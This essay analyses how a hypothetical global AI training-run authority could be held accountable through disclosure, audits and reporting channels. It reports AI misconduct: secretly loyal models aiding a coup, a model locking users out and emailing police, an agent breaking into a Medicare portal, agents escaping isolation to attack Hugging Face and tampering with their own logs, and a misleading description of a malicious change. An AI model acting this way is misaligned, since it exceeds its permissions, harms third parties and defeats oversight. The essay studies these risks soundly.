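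Law-following also offers no protection against a bad law. If the authority lawfully banned the hosting of a protest movement's website, its AI staff would enforce the ban. Some human inspectors might refuse on moral grounds. Developers could train a model to refuse too, but that would give it the power to overrule the law, and people would disagree about when it should use that power.

Refusal alone may not be enough either. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of AI systems were secretly loyal to its leader and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. Similarly, the authority's honest models could refuse to help close a critic's data centre while a few models with secret loyalties closed it. To stop this, the honest models would have to tell someone.

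### AI staff that report abuse

Some models have already tried to report wrongdoing. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on the model's testing, says that when the model found evidence of serious misconduct by users, it sometimes locked them out of computer systems or emailed the police and journalists. This happened when the model had suitable tools and instructions that encouraged it to act boldly. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

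False reports would be a serious problem even if nobody were trying to deceive the model. Suppose five of the authority's 10,000 decisions in a year are abuses. A model that reports 80 per cent of abuses and wrongly reports 1 per cent of proper decisions would produce four correct reports and about 100 false ones. Investigators who read 25 false reports for every correct one may stop reading carefully. A human whistleblower's willingness to risk her career is some evidence that she believes what she says. A model takes no such risk, so its reports should count as evidence only if they cite records that someone can check.

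People could also fabricate evidence. An evader might plant a forged memo suggesting that an inspection of his site was an act of revenge, hoping the model would halt it. The head of the authority might forge a court's approval for an illegal closure. A suspicious employee could call the court or ask a colleague, but a model may have only the information its operators give it. Digital signatures would let the model check whether the court had signed the order, but not whether the court had relied on false measurements.

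The hardest problem is that leaders may control both the model's instructions and the channel for its reports. Human whistleblowers already face a version of this. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's reporting channels for employees run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Its author, a journalist who helped report Snowden's leaks, writes that nearly all whistleblowers try official channels before they approach the media. An employee whose report disappears can still call a journalist from home, but the authority could block a model's messages, delete its records and retrain it to stop reporting.

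The model would therefore have to send its reports directly to an outside court, and officials would have to record every change to the model's instructions in the append-only log. The court could test the channel by planting ten fake abuses a year among the real cases. If officials were blocking half of all reports at random, the chance of all ten arriving would be about one in 1,000. But if officials could tell which cases were fake, they could let those reports through and block the rest.

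### Keeping people who know enough to object

Another option is to require a minimum number of human staff, but the leak model's estimates vary too widely to set that number. For a 45 per cent chance of exposure within five years, the authority would need 30,000 people who knew about the abuse at the lowest estimate of p, but only about 490 at the highest. At either estimate, making each person ten times more likely to speak up raises the chance of exposure as much as having ten times as many people. Rewards and a direct line to an outside court may therefore do more good than hiring more staff.

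Staff also have to know what is going on. An employee who spends her day clicking "approve" on AI recommendations adds to the head count but could go years without noticing an abuse. It would be better to require two people to read the complete file before each data centre is closed, with time to question the owner and visit the site. If the authority closed 300 data centres a year and each reader spent 20 hours on a file, this would take 12,000 hours a year, or about eight full-time jobs.

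Eight people would be cheap to employ, but the head of the authority could fill the posts with friends. The founders could instead recruit 300 part-time reviewers through national courts and assign each of them two files a year at random. Two reviewers would read each file, so ten baseless closures in a year would get 20 readings. If only one reviewer in ten would report a baseless closure, the chance of at least one report would be about 88 per cent. Power companies could reject any closure order that lacked both reviewers' signatures, so that leaders couldn't quietly drop the requirement.

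Giving more people access also increases the number who could sell an inspection schedule or reveal an informant's name, whereas AI staff have no use for a bribe. The authority could limit the damage by removing names from the files and giving reviewers only cases whose inspections had ended. Reviewers who needed to know whether an informant was credible would then have to ask a judge who knew her identity.

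Reviewing closures would not catch favouritism, because leaving an ally alone produces no closure file. People would also have to carry out some of the random inspections themselves and count the chips in the building. If the authority's AI had recorded 2,000 chips at an ally's site and the inspectors found 20,000, they could report the discrepancy.

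## Selective disclosure and staged openness

If inspectors report that the authority's AI missed 18,000 chips at an ally's site, officials could withhold that report and publish 50 others in which the counts matched. Every published figure would be accurate, but readers would get a false picture of how well the authority inspects its allies.

Some economists have argued that selective disclosure defeats itself, because sensible readers will suspect the worst about whatever officials leave out. The argument holds, but only if readers know the omitted information exists.

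### Why silence can give itself away

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who may hide facts about his product but can't lie about them, because the buyer can check. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, he reveals everything that matters to her. Sanford Grossman reached the same result with essentially the same argument.

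Suppose every closure order has a file whose evidence a fair reader would score from 0 (baseless) to 100 (overwhelming), with all scores equally common. Officials want each closure to look as well founded as possible. At first, readers assume an unpublished file is average and score it 50, so officials publish every file above 50. Readers then notice that the unpublished files must lie between 0 and 50 and lower their estimate to 25, so officials publish every file above 25.

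| Round | Readers' estimate for an unpublished file | Files that officials publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Above 50 |
| 2 | 25 | Above 25 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Above 12.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Above 6.25 |
| 10 | About 0.1 | Above about 0.1 |

Economists call this process unraveling. It stops only when officials gain nothing by hiding any file that scores above 0. Readers need only what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything officials withhold is as bad as it could be. They don't need the power to demand files.

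### When nobody knows whether a file exists

Managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when publishing it wouldn't reduce the firm's future earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation. If investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a bad forecast or doesn't have one.

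Suppose that a quarter of the authority's closures have no file, because officials acted in an emergency and never wrote one. Those closures are no better or worse than the rest, so they average 50. Unraveling now stops when officials are hiding every file that scores below 33. Half of the closures without a published file never had one, and the other half have hidden files that average about 17. Readers who see no file rightly estimate 33, whether the closure was made in a real emergency or has a hidden file that scores 2. Officials therefore gain nothing by publishing a file that scores less than 33.

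In general, if a fraction q of closures have no file, officials can hide every file that scores below

100 × √q / (1 + √q).

| Closures with no file | Score below which officials stay silent |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 25% | 33 |
| 50% | 41 |

Even a few missing files make it much easier for officials to conceal information. Officials also have a reason to write less down, or to say that they did. In 2007 Alberto Gonzales, then the US attorney general, repeatedly told senators that he couldn't recall details of the dismissal of several federal prosecutors. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* uses him as an example of a witness whose knowledge is as uncertain as the facts, and notes that his motives were still unclear about ten years later.

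Outsiders usually wouldn't know whether a secretive enforcer had ever measured an ally's data centre, so they couldn't assume the worst from its silence. The remedy is to make the existence of records public even when their contents are secret. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to know whether it has received information. If the authority had to log a commitment to a file for every closure, and a monthly result for every registered site, readers could assume the worst about any file it refused to open.

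### Choosing flattering records

Readers may know that 10,000 files exist but have time to read only a few. Milgrom also analysed this case and found that a salesman who can present only a limited number of facts presents the ones most favourable to his product. A sensible buyer isn't fooled, but she learns much less than she would from full disclosure.

Suppose an authority makes 10,000 decisions a year, each scored from 0 to 100 on how well justified it is, and officials choose the 20 best files for newspapers to read. If the scores are spread evenly, the weakest of those 20 will score about 99.8. If half of the decisions are baseless and the scores of the rest are spread evenly, the weakest will still score about 99.6. The published files would look almost identical whether or not half of the decisions were baseless.

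Something similar happened with antidepressants. In 2008 researchers compared the results of 74 trials in the US drug regulator's records with what journals had published. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials the regulator considered positive. Of the other 36, they had published only three as failures or doubtful results and 11 in a form that made them look successful. The remaining 22 were unpublished. Doctors who read only the journals couldn't have known this. The researchers could show it because the companies hadn't chosen which trials and results were in the regulator's records.

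### Declassifying to suit a policy

Officials can also choose which secrets to reveal. In July 2003 Lewis Libby, the US vice president's chief of staff, told a *New York Times* reporter about parts of a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons. He later testified that President George W. Bush had authorised this. The disclosure was meant to support the claim that Iraq had been trying to buy uranium. In the same estimate, State Department analysts called reports of Iraqi attempts to get uranium in Africa highly dubious.

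Some journalists call authorised anonymous disclosures "plants", to distinguish them from real leaks. Pozen argues in *The Leaky Leviathan* that the US government condemns leaks in public but tolerates many of them because they are useful. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks*, he describes leaks as a safety valve, a covert messaging system and a way to manage perceptions. He told WNYC Studios that the government had recently prosecuted only about 0.3 per cent of the leaks that agencies referred to the Justice Department. This leniency makes plants more believable, because if the government caught every real leaker, readers would know that any remaining anonymous story was authorised.

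Sagar (2013) replied that the government has been unable as well as unwilling to stop leaks, because of legal, technological and political constraints. The training-run authority might face fewer of these constraints, especially if AI systems did most of its work. Unauthorized leaks could then become rare while officials continued to plant stories. An official might tell a reporter that inspectors had just prevented a catastrophe, and any employee who knew from the file that this was false would break the law by correcting him.

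The founders could make planted leaks riskier for officials with a rule that once officials disclose part of a sealed file, a court may release the rest. The rule would have to cover anonymous disclosures too, and the court would need to find out who made them.

### Plausible but false explanations

If an AI model recommends closures, the authority may publish an explanation of how the model decides. Many simple explanations can fit the same complicated model, so officials can look for one that hides the model's bias. *Fairwashing* (2019) presents an algorithm, LaundryML, that searches for a short list of if-then rules that closely matches a model's decisions while appearing fair. It found such lists in experiments on real data.

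Suppose the authority's model examines 1,000 sites and recommends closing 60 of them, 50 because of their electricity use and 10 because their owners are critics of the authority. Officials publish an explanation saying that the model recommends closing unlicensed sites that use more than a certain amount of power. This explanation matches the model's decision in 990 of the 1,000 cases, but the ten exceptions are the sites owned by critics. The authority should therefore have to publish the cases that its explanation gets wrong as well as the percentage that it gets right.

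Officials can mislead a single owner in the same way. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, without mentioning that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group. She would then see no reason to complain of discrimination.

Testing an explanation on new cases may not reveal that it is false. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a false explanation designed for one set of people also fitted later decisions, and could even fit other models. They suggest measuring how much the apparent unfairness varies among explanations that match the model about equally well. If some explanations with 99 per cent accuracy show serious bias and others show none, the one officials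 chose is weak evidence about whether the model is fair.

### Good behaviour during tests

Volkswagen sold diesel models that could detect when they were being tested in a laboratory. When engineers from West Virginia University tested two of these models on ordinary roads, they measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit.

Officials can behave well only during tests, even without special software. If auditors announce that they will watch decisions in the first week of March, the authority can save its doubtful closures for the second week. Surprise visits help, but staff may still behave better while auditors are in the building. It would be safer for auditors to select past decisions from the log, because by the time officials learn which ones were selected, it is too late to make them more carefully.

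### Releasing part of the code

Twitter published part of the code that ranks users' posts in March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release highly redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. The code still revealed that the ranking formula gave a high weight to the chance that a user would reject a post, so people could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out. But without the trained models and the data, nobody could work out why a particular post had reached a particular person.

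In January 2026 the company, by then called X, published the code for a newer system. The 2023 release had shown that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, or 75 if the original author responded. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X left such weights out of the new release "for security reasons". A language model now did much of the ranking, and X included no information about the model's training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected that the release gave people the false impression that they could audit the system.

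X has since published a good deal more:

- **May 2026.** X (2026) added a version of the system that people could run from beginning to end.
- **July.** Musk promised to release the entire codebase and to let outside reviewers confirm that X was really using it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, was sceptical because Musk had not kept his promise to update the 2023 code.
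- **August.** X released its core ranking code and the filters for content that breaks its rules. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, notes that some parts also work outside X. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports X's statement that outside researchers had already trained and run its scoring system independently. Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool that will let users see*, reports that X still held back its advertising code and some details that people could use to game the ranking.

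The training-run authority could make the same kind of partial release. Suppose its program scores each site with the formula

score = a × electricity use + b × chip deliveries + c × officials' concern,

and the authority publishes everything except a, b and c. If c is zero, officials' opinions make no difference. If c is large enough, they decide every case. A reader of the published code couldn't tell which, although she would at least know that officials' concern was part of the formula and could ask about it.

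### Telling people late

A delay can make disclosure much less useful, even if officials eventually tell the whole truth. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending in an internal test. When it couldn't get data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from documents the government tabled in parliament in November.

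| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox for public tips, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this way of notifying the government unacceptable. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that he first gave the date of the breach as 18 July, which suggests how hard it was for outsiders to establish even basic facts. The agent had seen internal files and unpublished statistics but, according to the government, had not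 accessed personal information.

OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*) that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". That could well be true. But OpenAI could stay silent for those four weeks without arousing suspicion, because Australian agencies hadn't detected the breach and didn't know to ask about it. This is the situation Dye described.

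Australian officials didn't push for quick publication either. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Deadlines therefore shouldn't depend on what the two sides find convenient. In September OpenAI promised to report incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Counting from 12 August, those limits would have expired on 20 and 28 August. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, which weakens the promise. The authority's deadlines should run from the date staff first log an incident, and staff shouldn't be able to change that date later.

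### Scores for transparency

Outsiders who know exactly what a company could disclose can at least count what it leaves out. Academic researchers do this for developers of large AI models in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each developer out of 100. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, and Writer and AI21 Labs were also well above the rest. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling in 2025, but the scores aren't strictly comparable because the researchers designed new indicators for 2025.

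These low scores are a problem for the unraveling argument. Everyone knows that a company has information about how it trained its model, so it can't pretend to have none. Yet many companies stay silent. Only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted prepared their own reports, and the researchers wrote another six themselves. Some companies probably fear helping competitors, and perhaps few customers care enough to go elsewhere.

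A similar index could show whether the authority published less this year than last if the indicators stayed the same, even though there would be no rival to compare the authority with.

### Letting outsiders choose the files

The main countermeasure to selective disclosure is to let outsiders, rather than officials, choose which records the authority must open. The authority first commits to every record in its log. Outsiders should then choose at random, using numbers that officials couldn't have predicted when making the recorded decisions.

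Suppose outsiders inspect 300 of the year's 10,000 decisions, chosen at random. If 1 per cent of all decisions are abusive, the outsiders have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one abuse (1 − 0.99^300). If only one decision in the 10,000 is abusive, the chance is about 3 per cent.

| Abusive decisions among 10,000 | Chance of finding one with 300 openings | With 1,000 openings | With 3,000 openings |
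|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 97% |
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 30% |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting a habit of abuse but poor at detecting a single act, such as closing one newspaper's data centre before an election. Outsiders can improve their chances by sampling some kinds of decision more heavily. If only 300 of the 10,000 decisions are closures, they could open all of them, but would then have no openings left for decisions not to act, where favouritism is more likely to be hidden.

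Refusals to release files need strict rules. Suppose outsiders request the files on a random sample of 300 decisions, and officials may refuse 2 per cent of the requests, or six files, to protect informants. If 1 per cent of all decisions are abusive, the sample will contain about three abusive ones on average, and six refusals will be enough to hide all of them about 97 per cent of the time. Some files do have to stay secret, so a security-cleared overseer from a national court should read each file that officials refuse to publish. If officials withhold a file from the overseer too, outsiders should treat the decision as abusive.

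### What complaints add

People whom the authority has wronged know which file to open. Suppose one in 10,000 decisions is an abusive closure, and there is an even chance that the owner complains and gets her file opened. Opening 300 files at random gives a 3 per cent chance of finding the abuse. Allowing for her complaint as well raises that chance to about 51 per cent.

Complaints are very useful even if most are groundless. If 200 owners complained every year, outsiders could use 200 of the 300 openings on those owners' files and the other 100 on random ones. The chance of finding the single abuse would still be about 50 per cent.

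Owners complain more effectively if they have evidence. X's August release included a tool that lets some users download a record of how the company has labelled their accounts and posts over the past month. This record can support or refute a claim that X has secretly hidden them. *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026) describes a later addition to the tool. The authority could likewise send every owner a regular summary of its decisions about her site.

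Allies that the enforcer favours won't complain, but their competitors might, since a company that has to pay for a licence has good reason to notice a rival training a larger model without one. Competitors probably still wouldn't see most favouritism, so outsiders shouldn't give up random openings altogether.

### The case for partial disclosure

Much partial disclosure is honest. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers an explanation of why managers disclose selectively when releasing some of their information would hurt the firm. The authority would also have such information. It might seal a file with overwhelming evidence because the file names an informant, and readers who assumed the worst would be wrong. If readers treat every omission as proof of guilt, officials may also decide that publishing anything isn't worth the trouble.

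Incomplete releases can be useful too. Researchers learned from Twitter's redacted code, and their criticism of what was missing gave X specific things to add. OpenAI's notice to Australia was late, but it described a security flaw that the government didn't know about and could then deal with. OpenAI found the incident only because it had reviewed billions of old evaluation and training runs. Australia's inquiry will consider whether the company committed a crime, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to review their own past runs.

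Thickstun objects that partial disclosure can be worse than none if people mistake it for the whole. This seems right, but the authority could prevent most of the confusion by listing what it has left out and giving a reason for each omission. A list is also easier to test than a general promise of openness, because an overseer with clearance can pick a few omissions and check whether the reasons are true.

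Officials are more likely to volunteer bad news if hiding it is risky. Suppose a court fines the authority 1 unit for an abuse that it reports itself, and more for one that outsiders discover. If random openings are the only check and find a single abuse 3 per cent of the time, the fine for hiding it would have to be more than 33 units for reporting to cost less on average. If the victim's complaint raises the chance of discovery to 51 per cent, a fine of 2 units is enough.

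## Who can read what is disclosed, and act on it

A fine for hiding abuses deters officials only if someone reads the opened files, recognises an abuse and takes it to a court that can make the authority pay. Public records often go unread, and people who read them may have no way to act on what they find. Most of the evidence about when disclosure changes behaviour comes from settings much smaller than global enforcement, such as restaurant kitchens and village clinics.

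### The action cycle

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen policies that require companies or other bodies to publish specific facts. Some policies worked and others were costly failures. To find out where they went wrong, Fung and colleagues divided the process into steps, which they call the action cycle:

1. People notice the information.
2. They understand it.
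3. They change what they do because of it.
4. The organisation that disclosed it notices the change and improves its conduct.

The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 failed before the third step, because millions of Americans heard that the threat level had risen but didn't know what to do about it.

Successful transparency policies give people facts they want when and where they can use them. Elena Fagotto and Archon Fung make a similar argument, described by the Ash Center's *Transparency Policy Project*. They say calorie counts on menus change behaviour, while people often ignore privacy policies, because menus offer simple information and a real choice and privacy policies do not.

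People who learned of an abuse by the training-run authority couldn't switch to a different global enforcer. They would have to complain, sue, vote or refuse to cooperate, all of which take more effort than choosing a different product.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their latest health inspection grade in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but now customers could easily see the results.

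Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5 per cent more revenue than a B. They also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent.

The last finding is now in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and admissions were already falling. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion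 but agreed that Los Angeles had not improved significantly more than the rest of Southern California. They suggested that Los Angeles's grades might have had benefits beyond the county.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers and restaurants responded is still good. However, scores may have risen partly because inspectors became more lenient over time. The Transparency Policy Project reports signs of this, and cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego. Similarly, if newspapers ranked the authority's regional offices by the share of closures that courts upheld, an office could improve its figure by bringing better cases or by pressuring judges.

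The illness figure was also well known for sixteen years before anyone checked it thoroughly. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after 2003, and officials or commentators cited the figure in 61 per cent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

### Village clinics in Indonesia and Tanzania

Some villagers in Indonesia and Tanzania got much more help using information than Los Angeles diners did, but achieved less with it. For *Can Transparency and Accountability Programs Improve Health?*, Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial in each country, offering a programme to 100 communities and comparing them with 100 others. Trained facilitators told interested residents about problems with local care for mothers and newborns and helped them plan what to do.

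On average, the programme had no statistically significant effect on the care women received or on their sense that they could influence public services. The residents understood the information and most acted on it, but few got results.

| What residents achieved | Share of communities |
|---|---|
| Completed at least one planned activity | 87% |
| Succeeded in their goal, according to interviews at the time | About 45% |
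| Could recall a tangible improvement about 18 months later | 35% |
| Could recall at least two | 14% in Indonesia, 4% in Tanzania |

A lack of choice between health facilities can't fully explain why the programme had no average effect in either country. Nearly three quarters of the Tanzanian households surveyed had no such choice, but 82 per cent of the Indonesian households did.

Other trials that Arkedis and colleagues review had mixed results. In Uganda, one programme cut infant mortality by a third in a year, but a later programme closely modelled on it had no detectable effect. Indonesian villagers who learned exactly how much subsidised rice they were entitled to received 26 per cent more subsidy. It may be easier to demand a definite entitlement than to improve a whole service. If so, an owner who knows that the authority must explain a closure within two weeks is in a better position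 than a citizen who knows only that it inspects some regions less thoroughly.

### Shame and sanctions

Jonathan Fox, who directs the Accountability Research Center at American University, argues in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007) that transparency works through shame, so it may not affect the shameless. He distinguishes "clear" transparency, which reveals how an institution behaves, from "opaque" transparency, which doesn't. He also separates "soft" accountability, in which officials must answer questions, from "hard" accountability, which includes penalties or compensation.

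A restaurant with a bad grade loses customers even if its owner feels no shame, but the head of the training-run authority has no customers to lose. Even if he has to answer a journalist's questions about closing a data centre without grounds, he can give a poor answer and keep it shut. Only a court that can reopen the data centre or fine the authority provides hard accountability.

Individual officials may be easier to influence than the institution. An inspector has a reputation among her neighbours and former colleagues, and a national court might be able to prosecute her after she leaves the job. But if AI systems do most of the work, fewer people have a reputation or a career at risk.

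### Openness without honesty or understanding

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that transparency can end secrecy without reducing deception. Large amounts of unsorted information may make it harder to tell what is true, and people who know that everything they write will become public may write less honestly. She preferred "intelligent accountability", in which independent people with enough time and experience judge an institution's work.

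Her objection is strong against an authority that publishes a million pages and leaves readers to make sense of them, but weaker against records that people can test. An append-only log stops officials from changing their account later, which makes lying riskier, though still possible. Her independent judges would also need reliable records, so her alternative depends on some openness, though not necessarily to everyone.

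In *Seeing without Knowing* (2016), an article about making algorithms accountable, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency. For example, openness can achieve nothing if nobody has the power to act on it, organisations can bury important facts in a mass of material, and people can look inside a system without understanding it. Ananny and Crawford suggest looking "across" the whole arrangement of people and machines instead of just inside the code.

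This is good advice for anyone studying the authority, since its published program might be harmless while its officials choose which sites to feed into it. But looking across the arrangement requires the authority to disclose more, such as who gave each order and which complaints officials rejected. Ananny and Crawford argue against relying on openness alone, but they don't propose secrecy instead. It also matters little if most people never understand a record, as long as someone does and can convince the others.

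### Heartbleed and the xz back door

Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in OpenSSL in 2014, is the standard example of published code that too few people read closely. The OpenSSL project had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Each company that used the code could assume that another was checking it. After the flaw became public, large technology firms pledged several million dollars to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

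Ten years later, a single reader was enough to expose a back door. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, a compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained xz, then added the back door, which could have opened a huge number of servers to attack. Freund published a warning, and the organisations that distribute Linux withdrew the affected versions before they had spread widely.

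If 1,000 people look independently, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. The flaw therefore has a fair chance of being found even if most readers miss it. But Freund was partly lucky, since a better-made back door might not have slowed the logins.

His warning also worked because other engineers could confirm it and the distributors had strong reasons to act. A reader who found a back door in the authority's published code could convince others in the same way, but one who suspected that officials had invented an informant's report would have no comparable evidence to show them.

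### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

The records of an AI enforcer might be much longer than its code. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attempt to work out from the records what the agents had done and why.

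Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. Even at a million tokens each, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 working years.

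The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could use the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators could check only some of it. Until their third visit, they thought a word used throughout the messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects, when it was an agent's name.

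METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data and test how complete the data was. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Outsiders could test the authority's log the same way, by listing 100 data centres that had lost power and looking for an order or an innocent explanation for each.

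Agents had tampered with the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

METR also faced limits on what it could investigate and publish. The agreement covered seven questions and a fixed range of dates, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although METR wrote that the report noted any omission important to its conclusions. METR stood by its findings, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

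A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR accepts that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

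The credits came to about $300 per transcript. If each of the authority's 10,000 annual decisions left a record of similar length, reading a random 300 would cost about $90,000 and reading them all about $3 million, excluding staff. Governments could easily afford to read them all, but few newspapers could.

### Journalists, governments and paid auditors

Most people rely on someone else to find the important parts of a public record. Dai and Luca (2018), in *Digitizing Disclosure*, worked with San Francisco and the review website Yelp to study the effect of posting hygiene scores on Yelp, where people choose restaurants. This reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to the others.

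Journalists can turn a single file into a story that millions understand, as the Los Angeles television station did with its footage. They are less likely to spend months on routine decisions that may contain no story. They would probably find a closed newspaper's data centre much sooner than an ally's site that inspectors never visited.

National governments have more money, more experts and sometimes a strong motive to investigate. A government whose companies keep losing licences would look hard for evidence of favouritism, but it might also exaggerate what it found, or keep quiet in return for better treatment. Its bias matters less if the evidence is in the public log, because others can check the entry it cites.

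Auditors can read the tedious files that nobody else wants to read, as long as somebody pays them. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free credits. The founders of the authority could fund auditors through a fixed charge on every licence and let national courts distribute the money, so that officials couldn't cut the budget of an auditor who embarrassed them. Overseers with security clearance would still have to read the files these auditors couldn't see.

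### When the auditing AI shares a blind spot

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice to read the Hugging Face records, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and the AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer that METR had look at the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. METR saw no specific sign that either reviewer was lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

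Adding more reviewers helps little if they all make the same mistake. Suppose each AI auditor misses 20 per cent of abuses. If the misses are independent, three auditors together will miss only 0.8 per cent. But if half of each auditor's misses come from a shared blind spot, three auditors together will miss about 10 per cent, and using a hundred auditors will not reduce that share much further.

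If the same developer makes both the authority's model and the auditing model, it could secretly make both loyal to an official. Even an honest developer might depend on the authority for its next training licence, which would give it a reason not to sell an auditor that finds too much. The authority also writes the log entries that the auditing AI reads, and could word them to influence the AI's judgement.

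Auditors could reduce these risks by using models from several developers and running them on their own computers. Some checks don't need an AI model. An ordinary program can find every closure order that lacks a court's signature, and anybody can read the program. For the other checks, people could review a random sample of the files that the AI had passed, though they would find its mistakes only if they could recognise an abuse themselves.

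### Knowing that others know

Readers who understand the log correctly may still do nothing if each thinks she is alone. Suppose 100 power companies each read the log and find that the authority illegally closed a critic's data centre. The authority can punish a few disobedient companies but couldn't cope if 30 refused its orders at once. Every company would refuse if it expected at least 29 others to do the same. But each read the log privately and doesn't know what the others found, so they all keep obeying.

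They lack common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A front-page story or a court ruling read out in public can create it. Private letters to all 100 companies might not, even if they contained the same facts.

Rulers seem to understand the difference. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied millions of Chinese social media posts and reported in 2013 that censors often left harsh criticism of the government alone. They were much more likely to delete posts that could lead to collective action, even if the posts supported the government. The training-run authority could similarly leave its log open while settling each complaint privately on condition that the owner said nothing. A rule against confidential settlements would help, as would a fixed date each year on which auditors publish their findings together.

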